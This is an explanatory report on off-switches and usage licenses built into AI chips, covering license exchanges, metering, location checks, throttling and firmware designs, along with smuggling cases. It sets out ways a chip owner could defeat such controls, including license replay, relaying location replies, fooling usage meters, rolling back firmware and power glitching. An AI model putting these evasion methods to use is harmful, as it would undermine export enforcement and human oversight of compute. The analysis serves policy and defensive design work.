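# Off-switches and usage licenses built into AI chips: how they work and how well they resist attack

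## What a license-based off-switch is

A license-based off-switch is a mechanism in an AI chip that halts the chip unless it keeps receiving new licenses, which are digital messages that each allow a limited amount of work. The party that issues them, called the authorizer, could be a chip maker, a regulator or a group of governments. So far the designs are mostly proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and places enforcement built into the chip among the least mature.

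A pending criminal case shows the problem that such a switch would address. On 1 October 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that one purchase order covered 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips for about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, and the United States did not then require an export license (the legal permission to sell abroad) to ship such hardware to Malaysia. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, a co-conspirator wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone on to China. No court has yet tested these allegations. An H100 has nothing built in that would make it run worse in China than in Malaysia.

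The law has since tightened. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires an export license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain buyers headquartered in the US, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Officials now see the paperwork before such a sale, but a convincing false end-user statement could still get past them.

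Diversion of this kind is large, though nobody knows how large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The range is wide because the detection rate could be anywhere between 10 and 80 percent. Two cases make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases. One involves servers made by Supermicro, and the other involves chips apparently missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Customs records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from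 Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

### Why the switch acts on silence

A remote command to turn off an H100 that has reached the wrong country works only if the chip receives it. Someone must know where the chip is on the network, the network must carry the message, and the chip must have a working receiver. The chip's owner controls all of this and can filter the traffic, disconnect the building from the internet or shield the room against radio. The owner can still train a model after doing so, because training depends on fast links between the chips inside the building and doesn't need a link to the outside.

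Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds the mechanism as a dead man's switch, like the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The chip stores a number called the usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid license arrives and falls as the chip works. The chip halts whenever the allowance is zero. No "off" message has to reach it, and an owner who cuts the network cable also stops new licenses from arriving.

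A license can also reach the chip without a live connection. In offline licensing, the chip checks each license by itself, so the license can travel by any route. Petrie mentions satellite links and physically transported storage devices as fallbacks. This matters for lawful owners of isolated data centers, who would otherwise have to connect them to the internet. However, these owners become dependent on the authorizer, because if it stops issuing licenses for longer than a license lasts, lawfully used chips stop working too.

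### One chip under five controls

People often discuss the off-switch together with several other controls. To see how they differ, suppose one H100 from the Kuala Lumpur shipment now runs in a data center in Shenzhen.

An export license governs the sale of a chip. The US Department of Commerce can refuse the license, attach conditions to it or prosecute someone who lied to get it, but its authority covers people and companies, not the chip itself. An H100 smuggled to Shenzhen keeps working while investigators go through shipping and bank records. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that in recent cases investigators pieced together what had happened months or years after the chips had left.

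Location verification would alert the authorities sooner. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a version in which a server in a known place sends the chip a short message and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber needs about 10 microseconds to travel a kilometer and back, so a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds puts the chip at most about 500 km away by fiber, well short of China. The H100 in Shenzhen could not reply in time, which would give the authorities grounds for suspicion but would not stop the chip from computing. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Senate, might also require periodic location verification, among other measures, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

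A chip's location in China does not prove that it is contraband. According to congressional committee data cited in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Anyone acting on a location report would need to know which chips are allowed there.

Usage reporting concerns what the chip does, wherever it is. The H100 already contains counters for arithmetic operations and data traffic, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses how hardware could turn these counts into reports that outsiders can trust without seeing the owner's code or data. One chip's report would be of little use until it was combined with reports from thousands of others. A US executive order of 2023,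 since revoked, asked developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take one H100 some 3,000 years at its peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. The smuggler in Shenzhen would presumably send no reports. Nvidia's existing monitoring service has this weakness, as Rajaraman and colleagues note, because it relies on software that the operator installs and can remove.

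With a fixed performance cap, the manufacturer makes the chip permanently weaker. Nvidia developed the H20 this way to comply with an earlier version of the export rules. If our H100 had such a cap, it would be equally slow in Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur, and for a hospital and a weapons laboratory. CNAS describes a more flexible option, a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which the exporter could adjust after the sale. This would leave a single H100 useful for small jobs but keep a large group of them from training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models.

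With an off-switch, the H100 in Shenzhen would run until its allowance ran out and then halt. The authorizer would not have to find the chip, only to stop signing licenses for it. But the authorizer would need to know that the chip had been diverted, and license requests might not reveal this, because licenses are data and can easily be forwarded across borders. In one smuggling case that CNAS recounts, the smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed 2,400 chips in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. If those chips had carried off-switches, the shell company could have kept requesting licenses from Malaysia and forwarding them to China.

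Rajaraman and colleagues combine a location check with an expiring license. In their design, a radio inside the chip's package answers timed challenges through a 5G base station at an approved site, and each answer that arrives in time gives the chip a short permission to compute (an "execution lease"). The chip halts if its lease expires without being renewed, so blocking the radio also halts it. They chose expiring leases over an earlier scheme that erased the chip's key after one failed check, because any useful time limit will sometimes reject a chip at an approved site (about once in a thousand checks in their design), and erasure would eventually disable that chip permanently. They have tested the design only in simulation, where the check caught every attempt to relay answers from 300 km away. The chip needs a live connection to an approved cell, so the design loses the main convenience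 of offline licensing.

### The parts a license depends on

A license is only a string of bits, and the chip's owner may want to forge one. All the designs draw on the same few standard techniques to prevent this.

The most important part of a license-based off-switch is the digital signature. The authorizer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature for each license. The chip holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't produce one. Someone who took the chip apart and read every bit in it still couldn't write a valid license. To do that, they would need to steal the authorizer's private key.

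Shared-key cryptography uses the same secret to produce and check a proof of authenticity, so both the authorizer and the chip must hold a copy. Petrie would include some circuits of this type in case quantum computers one day break the common public-key methods. But the chip's copy of the secret sits inside hardware that the attacker owns, and anyone who extracts it can forge licenses for every circuit that shares it.

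An owner could try to keep the chip running by copying a genuine license and presenting it again every day. To prevent this, the chip generates a nonce, a value used only once. The authorizer signs a license for that nonce alone, and the chip accepts the license only while the nonce is current.

Nonces can come from a random number generator. Petrie proposes using a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output flips back and forth with small timing irregularities that the circuit turns into random bits. One published version needs only about 70 transistors. An attacker who could make the generator repeat its output could reuse old licenses, so the quality of the randomness matters as much as the strength of the signature.

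A chip can also count the licenses it has used, which requires memory that nobody can reset to an earlier value. An antifuse starts as a gap in a circuit, and a pulse of high voltage turns the gap into a permanent connection. A row of antifuses can therefore store the count, or a secret key that the factory wrote into it.

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and runs its internal controllers, beneath the operating system. Manufacturers can update it after a sale, so it is the quickest way to add an off-switch. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes using such an update to add licensing to existing chips, if they have certain common security features.

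Owners could bypass the licensing check by installing firmware that lacks it. The usual defense is secure boot, in which the chip verifies the manufacturer's signature on its firmware each time it starts and runs only firmware that passes. This verification has to start from something that no other component verifies, typically a little code and a public key fixed in the hardware at the factory. Engineers call this the root of trust. Open-source designs for it include OpenTitan and Caliptra, and the iPhone uses the same principle to block unauthorized software.

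### Where the idea came from

The current debate began with *Secure, Governable Chips*, a proposal by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that CNAS (2024) published with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in January 2024. The report introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" for secure components, in the chip or in hardware attached to it, that a government could use to apply its policies. It warned that broad export controls were hard to enforce, alienated partner countries and pushed foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their supply chains. Controls on individual chips might do less of that damage.

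Later the same year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions to exempt items from export control categories 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The US government had itself raised this possibility in October 2023, when it tightened the chip rules. It asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and said that chips with such features could then be exempt. Much of the technology was already in commercial use. CNAS notes that some chip firms offered "operating licenses" that let them deactivate certain features remotely. The new proposals differed in that the chip's owner might spend heavily to defeat the lock.

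The off-switch has two proposed purposes. The first is to make smuggling unprofitable by making diverted chips useless. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for keeping AI chips from terrorists and small hostile states, on the same reasoning once applied to uranium, though the chip feature it proposes is location checking. The second purpose is to enforce limits on AI development. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a common training method produces power-seeking systems able to develop biological weapons. Regulators would then want a way to stop that kind of training quickly, including on chips they cannot inspect. O'Gara and colleagues add that states might agree on limits more easily if each could be confident that the others' chips complied with them.

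These purposes have different requirements. To counter smuggling, only exported chips need the lock, and the authorizer only has to decide who may hold them. To limit AI development, lawful chips at home need it too, and the authorizer must somehow judge what they are being used for. The party with a reason to break the lock may then be a leading AI company or a government that has signed the agreement.

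### Three attackers

Whether an off-switch is strong enough depends on who is trying to defeat it. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states, and Petrie's assumptions about attackers fit the last two. All of them would have the chip in their possession, so they could choose its software, power supply and surroundings, and open it up.

The commercial evader wants chips to use or sell at a profit. It uses false papers, shell companies that cost a few thousand dollars, and whatever software tricks or repair services it can buy. It gives up when unlocking a chip costs more than the chip will bring in, and Epoch AI's cases give a rough idea of that limit. In one, about 2,000 chips worth some $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. The markup was around $26,000 a chip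 in the first case and $10,000 in the second, and it has to cover smuggling as well as any unlocking. If locks became common, scarcity could push the markup higher.

The covert group has more money and a specific goal. Petrie's example is a secret $1 billion project with serious hardware expertise, and his designs are meant to stop unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Buying 10,000 H100s would cost $250 million at $25,000 each, a typical manufacturer's price in Epoch AI's cases. That leaves at most $75,000 a chip for unlocking, before the group pays for a building, electricity or staff. The group also has to stay hidden, which limits the specialists it can hire and the laboratories it can use.

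A state can work in the open. Petrie assumes that it may be involved in designing or manufacturing the chips, may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography, and already owns advanced equipment for attacking hardware. Money hardly constrains it, and a government that wants the computing power badly enough may accept a method that is far too expensive for a smuggler. CNAS warns that commercial hardware security is not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the device, which describes both the covert group and the state.

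## How a chip obtains, spends and loses a license

The cheapest attacks on an off-switch exploit gaps in the exchange of messages that gives a chip permission to run, and some need only software. Even an attacker with a good laboratory would prefer these attacks to cutting into the chip.

### The exchange, step by step

Suppose an H100-class chip with an off-switch has just powered on in a lawful data center. Its usage allowance is zero, so it can't do any work for its owner yet. In Petrie's 2025 design, the exchange then runs as follows:

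1. The chip generates a nonce and remembers it.
2. The owner's software sends the nonce to the authorizer as a request.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for that nonce and a stated amount of work.
4. The chip checks that the signature fits its built-in public key and that the nonce is the one it remembers.
5. If both are right, the chip credits the amount to its usage allowance and retires the nonce.
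6. The allowance falls by one with each operation.
7. At zero the chip halts, unless another license has arrived in the meantime.

The owner carries the messages in both directions and could read, delay or destroy them. None of this would let the owner run the chip without a license, because the messages contain no secrets and an unlicensed chip halts.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) uses a device ID and a serial number instead of a nonce. The device ID ties each license to one chip, and the chip accepts a license only if its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before. The authorizer can then issue licenses in advance, without waiting for the chip to request them. However, the chip must store the highest number it has used in memory that the owner can't rewrite and that keeps its contents when the power is off.

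Without a nonce or a serial number, the owner could reuse one genuine license forever. Signing the chip's record of used licenses would not prevent this, because the owner could copy the memory before using a license and restore the copy afterwards, with its signature still valid. Petrie's chip records the serial number before crediting the allowance, so an owner who cuts the power between the two steps loses the license instead of being able to reuse it.

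A random nonce prevents license reuse only if it never repeats. Petrie estimates the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one at about 10^-25, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. The inputs he lists multiply to 3.6 trillion, which makes a match ten times less likely. He also describes nonces made from counters, which need no randomness.

The signature prevents forgery only if it covers the whole message. If it covered only the nonce, the owner could change a license for one day of work into one for ten years. The owner must also be unable to replace the public key on the chip, since a chip that held the owner's key would accept licenses the owner had signed.

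Without a device ID or a nonce, a license for one chip would also work on thousands of others. The same would happen if owners could edit device IDs, because they could give all their chips the same one. Random nonces prevent this copying because two chips will practically never produce the same nonce. However, a random nonce doesn't identify the chip it came from, so an owner with 100 approved chips and 100 smuggled ones could send in nonces from the smuggled ones. The authorizer could limit this owner to 100 chips' worth of licenses, but to cut off particular chips, it would need each chip to sign its requests with its own private key. An attacker could then try to extract that key from the chip, a risk that public-key licensing otherwise avoids.

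### What the chip should count

Kulp and colleagues at RAND divide a licensing mechanism into a license, a meter that tracks use, and a throttling action that restricts the chip when the license runs out. O'Gara and colleagues, who use the same division, point to products that already contain some of these parts. Intel On Demand sells licenses that unlock processor functions, and secure boot is an extreme form of throttling because it prevents a chip with the wrong firmware from starting.

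An owner who can't forge a license may still be able to make it last longer by fooling the meter. The candidates differ in what they measure and in how an owner could keep the count low:

| What the chip counts | What this measures | How an owner could under-report |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Time since the license began, busy or idle | Slow the clock by disturbing its temperature or power supply |
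| Clock cycles | Running time, weighted by the chip's speed | Interfere with the signal that reaches the counter |
| Arithmetic operations | Calculation done | Switch to a kind of arithmetic that the meter doesn't count |
| Energy | How hard the hardware works | Interfere with the power sensor, or run the chip more efficiently |
| Memory traffic | Movement of model weights and data | Rearrange the calculation to reuse data already on the chip |
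| Traffic between chips | Work shared across many chips | Divide the job so that the chips exchange less |

Some entries in the last column are ordinary good engineering. A programmer who halves a model's memory traffic breaks no rule, but a license measured in memory traffic would then allow twice the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors counting arithmetic operations when setting limits on AI training. It would keep memory traffic for secondary checks because it varies too much from system to system.

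Petrie measures usage in clock cycles because all AI chips can count them and they track running time closely, which is enough for his aim of switching chips on or off. A chip probably also has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. Comparing different quantities would catch more tampering. For example, a low cycle count combined with high energy use would look suspicious. Without a penalty for such a mismatch, the owner could keep trying until a trick worked, so Petrie suggests that the chip discard the rest of its current license. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would also lose the rest of the license.

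AI chips already count many of these quantities to help programmers find slow code. Those counters are unsuitable as they stand because users can reset them, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. A secure meter would need a count that users can't alter and that resets only when allowed, for instance when the license is renewed. The chip also has to compare this count with the allowance often. Petrie would tie the comparison to operations that no useful program can avoid, so that software can't skip it.

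### One day's allowance

An H100 under load runs at roughly 1.8 billion clock cycles per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a license for one day needs

1.8 × 10^9 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 cycles.

The sample license in Petrie's 2024 paper allows 10^15 cycles, enough for about six and a half days. An owner who halved the clock speed would make the license last twice as long but get about the same amount of work from the chip.

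At its peak of about 10^15 operations per second, the chip could do 8.6 × 10^19 operations in a day. Large training jobs run well below peak, and at an assumed 40 percent the chip would do 3.5 × 10^19. A covert group with 10,000 such chips would get 3.5 × 10^23 operations from one day's licenses. The group would need about 290 days of licenses to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the revoked US executive order required developers to report a model.

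Smuggled chips would usually have less than a day of allowance left. The allowance resets to zero when a chip loses power, so a chip unplugged in Kuala Lumpur would not work when it reached Shenzhen. Chips would keep a full day's allowance only if they stayed in place and kept running, as they would if a lawful owner lost approval overnight.

This protection burdens lawful owners. A power cut erases whatever is left of each chip's license, which is half a day on average with daily licenses and more than three days with Petrie's sample license. The authorizer then has to issue replacements, and an owner could falsely report power cuts to get extra licenses.

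### Saved licenses

With serial numbers, an owner can keep unused licenses in a file and send the file with the smuggled chip. Thirty saved daily licenses per chip would let the covert group's 10,000 chips do about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold. With 290 per chip, the group could complete all 10^26 operations after the authorizer stopped issuing new licenses.

The cost of building such a reserve depends on how the authorizer issues licenses. If it issues one per chip per day, the owner can save a license only by leaving a chip idle for a day. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip is useful for about three years, so 290 idle days would use up roughly a quarter of its life, or about $6,600 of a $25,000 chip. The covert group could afford that, but would have to wait most of a year. If the authorizer instead sent licenses in quarterly batches to reduce administrative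 work, every owner would start each quarter with a 90-day reserve without leaving any chips idle.

Petrie's remedy is attestation, in which the chip signs a report about its own state with a private key. The authorizer would issue new licenses only after seeing a report that the chip had used the old ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving the chip a clock that keeps calendar time, so that licenses can expire even if the owner hasn't used them. The clock needs a battery to run while the chip is unplugged, and it gives attackers another target, because slowing it to half speed doubles the life of every saved license. A license can also limit both compute and time. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models a system in which the people affected by an AI agent periodically decide whether it may continue. Each approval becomes a signed license with a compute budget and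 an expiry date.

With random nonces, saved licenses are useless because the chip accepts a license only for its current nonce. An owner could still request and redeem licenses one after another to build up a large allowance inside the chip. A cap on the allowance would prevent this, and even without a cap, the chip would lose its allowance when the power went off.

### License length and outages

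Shorter licenses leave less work for a diverted chip, but they also leave less time to repair a broken connection. To see how these are related, let A be the most work a chip can have in reserve, in days, counting both its allowance and any saved licenses. Let R be the number of days between renewals. Just before a renewal, the chip has A − R days left. If the connection fails at that moment, a lawful chip halts after

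T = A − R days,

so T is the longest outage that the owner can be sure to survive. If the authorizer instead cuts off a chip that has just renewed, the chip keeps working for

A = T + R days.

Each day of reserve that protects a chip against outages therefore also lets it work for another day after it loses its approval. A chip that renews daily needs a four-day reserve to survive three days without contact, which would give the covert group's 10,000 chips about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. Renewing hourly would reduce the reserve to just over three days, and no renewal schedule could bring it below three. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that owners have time to find another way to send their messages.

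Frequent renewal has drawbacks. Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of security blocks in each chip, small circuits that check licenses independently. Their nonces, random numbers used only once, add up to about 10 kilobytes per exchange. For 10,000 chips, that means 100 megabytes leaving the building each day with daily renewal, and 2.4 gigabytes with hourly renewal. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so a guard at an isolated site couldn't tell whether someone had hidden stolen information among them. In the firmware design, memory limits how often licenses can be renewed. Petrie would record used licenses in one-time-writable memory, where existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one bit per license, 100 bits would last three years only if each license ran for about 11 days.

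Shortening licenses usually does little against smuggling, because the authorizer keeps renewing a diverted chip's license until it discovers the diversion. If discovery takes D days and each license lasts A days, the chip can work for up to D + A days after it is diverted. Investigators have often needed months or years to discover a diversion, so cutting A from seven days to one barely changes the total. Short licenses are most useful when the authorizer already knows which chips it wants to stop. Against smugglers, the authorizer would do better to reduce D, for example by checking a chip's location before each renewal.

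### Licenses tied to place

Rajaraman and colleagues describe a scheme, PowerCATS (2026), that responds to one failed location check by erasing the key a chip needs to decrypt its startup code. The scheme sends its timed checks through the power line, a poor medium for precise timing because appliances switching on and off disturb the signal. The published delay model also assumes that messages never wait in a queue.

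5G CATS, a design by Rajaraman and colleagues (November 2026), combines 5G checks with expiring leases. A server challenges the chip at unpredictable times. The chip sends an encrypted reply containing the identity of the 5G cell it is using and a running number that prevents reuse of old replies. If the reply is genuine, on time and from an approved cell, the server signs a new lease.

The attack that matters most is a relay, in which the owner moves the chip elsewhere and forwards its radio messages over optical fiber to the approved cell. The replies are then genuine but late. At about 10 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, the attacker needs some slack in the time limit. If T_limit is the slowest reply that the server accepts and T_min is the fastest reply from an honest chip, a relay can stay hidden up to a distance of roughly

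(T_limit − T_min) / 10 microseconds per km.

Rajaraman and colleagues set the limit so that 99.9 percent of honest replies arrive in time. In their simulation of 5G's low-latency service, the spread between the two times was 2.60 milliseconds, which gives 260 km. On an ordinary 5G cell it was 39.28 milliseconds, or more than 3,900 km. The difference comes mostly from waiting for permission to transmit. The low-latency cell lets devices send every 1.25 milliseconds, but the ordinary cell lets them send only every 10 milliseconds, so a late reply there often goes out at the same time as a punctual one.

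The simulated server rejected 1 percent of replies relayed over 50 km, 27 percent over 150 km, 99 percent over 250 km and all of them from 300 km. Chips relayed over 150 km or less would therefore still receive most of their leases. To catch them, the server flags any chip that misses at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip has about a one in a million chance of missing that many, if its misses are independent. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied this rule to the simulated timings, it flagged none of 20 honest chips, 14 of 20 relayed over 50 km, and all 20 at 100 km, after a median of 374 checks. At one check per minute, that would take about six hours. D would be much shorter than with an investigation lasting months, though an approved site close to a border would remain a weak spot.

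In the same replay, permanent erasure would have disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips on the fast cell. This is close to the expected number, about 13, because an honest chip with a 0.1 percent chance of failing each check has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of failing at least one in 1,000.

Leases make a missed check less disruptive for a single chip, but large clusters are more sensitive to misses. The replay assumed one lease per successful check. With 10,000 chips, about ten would miss each round and halt until the next one, and a training job that needs all its chips in step would almost always be waiting for some of them. If each lease lasted two rounds, a chip would halt only after two misses in a row. That would happen somewhere in the cluster about once in 100 rounds, again assuming independent misses. Rajaraman and colleagues let whoever deploys the system choose the lease length.

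Assuming that replies are delayed independently favors the design, because a busy cell would probably delay many at once. The simulated cell served one chip, 300 meters away with a clear line of sight and no other traffic, while a real cell might serve thousands. Rajaraman and colleagues' design checks the phone company's records to confirm which cell a chip is using, but they did not simulate that check. They also left out the quantum-resistant key exchange that the design calls for, and two features that should shorten the wait to transmit. The leases exist only as a calculation on recorded delays, with time limits fitted to those same delays. The whole design also assumes that the owner can't tamper with the chip's package, which contains the radio and the lock.

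### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

A chip without a valid license could also keep running at reduced speed, which would soften the effect of an outage or a missed location check. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton, describes how a chip could slow AI workloads while leaving other kinds of software mostly unaffected.

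They act on the chip's memory system, because language models depend heavily on moving data. A model's work on a request has two phases. In the prefill phase, it processes the whole prompt at once, with a great deal of calculation on data it can reuse. In the decode phase, it produces the answer piece by piece and spends much of its time waiting for data. Two of the chip's memories matter here: the L2 cache, a store that all the processing cores share, and the smaller shared memory inside each core. Ma and colleagues simulated an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, and measured how much speed each phase lost when they cut a resource to one eighth or made a delay eight times longer:

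| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower L2 response to each request | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer L2 responses per second | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

No single control slows both phases much, so a chip would need at least two of them. The circuits are small, with about 10,000 one-bit storage elements or fewer per control. The controls for prefill also act quickly. The slowest is the cut in cache size, which takes up to 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect because old data stays in the cache until new data replaces it. At the A100's clock rate, that is about 57 microseconds (the paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error). The controls generally slowed six test programs from fields such as graphics and scientific computing much less, though switching off whole cores slowed nearly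 everything.

These results come from simulations of models answering requests. Training also relies on large matrix multiplications, so the prefill controls may work there too, but Ma and colleagues did not test this. Any policy that aims to limit training therefore lacks that evidence.

Their purpose also differs from that of licensing. They want to restrain an AI system that has started to behave dangerously, so their controls slow the chip when it receives a signal. If the signal comes from outside, the chip must verify it cryptographically, and an owner could block it, as with a remote "off" command. Connecting the controls to a usage allowance would avoid this problem, because the chip would run at full speed only while it had permission and slow down when the permission ran out.

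However, a slowed chip keeps working indefinitely. At 20 percent of its normal speed, a diverted chip would do 73 full days' worth of work in a year, compared with four days for a chip that has a four-day reserve and then stops completely. A group could also make up for the lost speed by collecting five times as many chips. Slowing is therefore better suited to brief lapses by lawful owners than to smuggling. An authorizer could combine slowing with a hard stop by letting a chip run slowly for a few days before it halts.

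Ma and colleagues assume that a human attacker may have the chip in hand but can't alter its circuits. This rules out software attacks on the controls, because no program can see or change them. It also leaves out covert groups and states, which might be able to alter the circuits. These attackers might need to change only a few places, because each control takes its setting from a selection signal on the chip.

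## Designs with one checkpoint: firmware licensing and guarded processors

The simplest off-switch checks licenses in one place. This keeps the design small, and a manufacturer may be able to add it to chips it has already sold. But anyone who defeats that check can use the whole chip, so the design's security depends heavily on what protects the check. In the cheapest design, the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects it. A more ambitious design puts a separate processor inside an enclosure that reacts when someone breaks in.

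### Licensing by firmware update

Petrie's 2024 design adds the license check to the chip's firmware. After the update, an H100 would start like this:

1. Before the firmware runs, the hardware verifies the manufacturer's signature on it and compares its version number with a minimum stored on the chip.
2. The firmware looks for a license in local memory. It checks the authorizer's signature, the device ID and the serial number, and rejects absurd allowances such as negative ones.
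3. If there is no valid license, the chip reports an error and does no work for its owner.
4. If there is one, the firmware permanently records the serial number and adds the licensed clock cycles to the usage allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The firmware file contains the authorizer's public key, so if an owner replaced that key, the file would fail the signature check in step 1. This also makes the manufacturer's signing key more powerful than the authorizer's. Someone who stole the manufacturer's key, or persuaded an employee to sign one altered file, could produce firmware with no license check for every chip of that model. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, but that would not protect against altered firmware.

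The design needs firmware verification, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory, and it fails if any of them is missing.

Without firmware verification, the owner could install firmware that skips the license check. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes a similar weakness in Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. A small controller manages the GPU's memory, and the operating system loads the controller's firmware from an ordinary, unverified file. In an attack called MOLE, someone who controls the operating system replaces this firmware and can then copy protected data at over 40 megabytes per second or alter the answers of AI models. The owner of an AI chip normally controls the operating system too. If AI chips had this weakness, an owner could use one altered file to unlock 10,000 of them without touching the hardware.

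The chip must also run the same firmware it verified. Hasan's proposed defense locks the firmware's memory after the check so nobody can overwrite the firmware before it runs. The check added 1.34 milliseconds on average, though Hasan tested it only in emulation.

Without rollback protection, the owner could reinstall firmware that Nvidia signed before the licensing update, which would have a valid signature and no license check. The chip prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only rise. For chips already sold, however, the owner has to install the update and raise the number. Petrie would make both steps a condition of the warranty, or of favorable treatment in future export licensing, and ask owners to attest that they had taken them. A smuggler in China has no reason to comply, so the update would do little about the chips already there. A flaw in any later release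 would also remain exploitable on chips whose owners stopped updating before it was fixed.

The chip stores the minimum version number and the record of used licenses in secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner can't rewrite. An owner who could restore the memory's earlier contents could run old firmware and reuse old licenses. If a chip has too little of this memory, Petrie proposes that it request a new license, tied to a nonce, each time it starts. The chip then no longer needs a record of used licenses, but it still needs secure storage for the version number.

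A chip with all these features can still be vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that briefly disturbing the power supply can make a signature check pass when it should fail. Chips can guard against this by repeating the check and comparing the results. The attack is also harder to spread than altered software, because it involves work on each board and the chip verifies its firmware again at every start.

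### Could existing chips use it within a year?

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment about a year. His evidence that existing chips were ready was Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, which lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. He inferred that the chip must have secure memory, since rollback protection can't work without it.

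Other accounts support this. Ansari, drawing on the RAND report, describes keys fused into the H100 during manufacturing, firmware that the chip verifies at startup, and signed reports about the chip's state. Petrie and Aarne add that Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processor cores, some of which run the GPU System Processor, which can reach everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. The license check could therefore run on the GPU itself and could probably halt the chip.

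Nvidia's brief omits some important details, including how much secure memory is still free for recording licenses. It also describes a separate component that checks the firmware before the GPU may start. An attacker can reach the connections between components on a board more easily than wires inside a chip. Only Nvidia can settle these questions and sign the new firmware.

If the manufacturer cooperates, the engineering could therefore plausibly take a year, not counting the time needed to persuade the manufacturer or to get owners to install the update. In April 2026, Ansari considered licensing built on existing security features possible in the near term, but judged that a version able to resist states still needed research and development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing chips could withstand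 well-resourced states.

The firmware also needs a usage meter, and the cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters already on the chip. The RAND proposal would add logic that compares their readings with a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this the weakest of the main approaches, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them. New firmware could prevent owners from resetting the counters, but an attacker who defeated the firmware would also control the meter. Ansari would use the counters for domestic rules, where data center operators cooperate, and guarded processors for international agreements.

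In RAND's version, a chip whose license expires falls to 1 percent of its normal performance, so in a year it would do less work than it normally does in four days. This is much harsher than slowing the chip to 20 percent, but still leaves the owner enough speed to diagnose a fault or load a new license.

### Earlier locks on commercial chips

Intel On Demand, which sells licenses for extra functions on server processors, is one precedent. Ansari describes it as commercially viable, so at least some customers accept hardware that depends on licenses. It is weak evidence about security, though, because companies that tamper with their servers risk losing warranties and support contracts, and an Intel processor still works without the extra functions. An AI chip with an off-switch would be useless without a license, so its owner would have a much stronger reason to try to bypass the license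 check.

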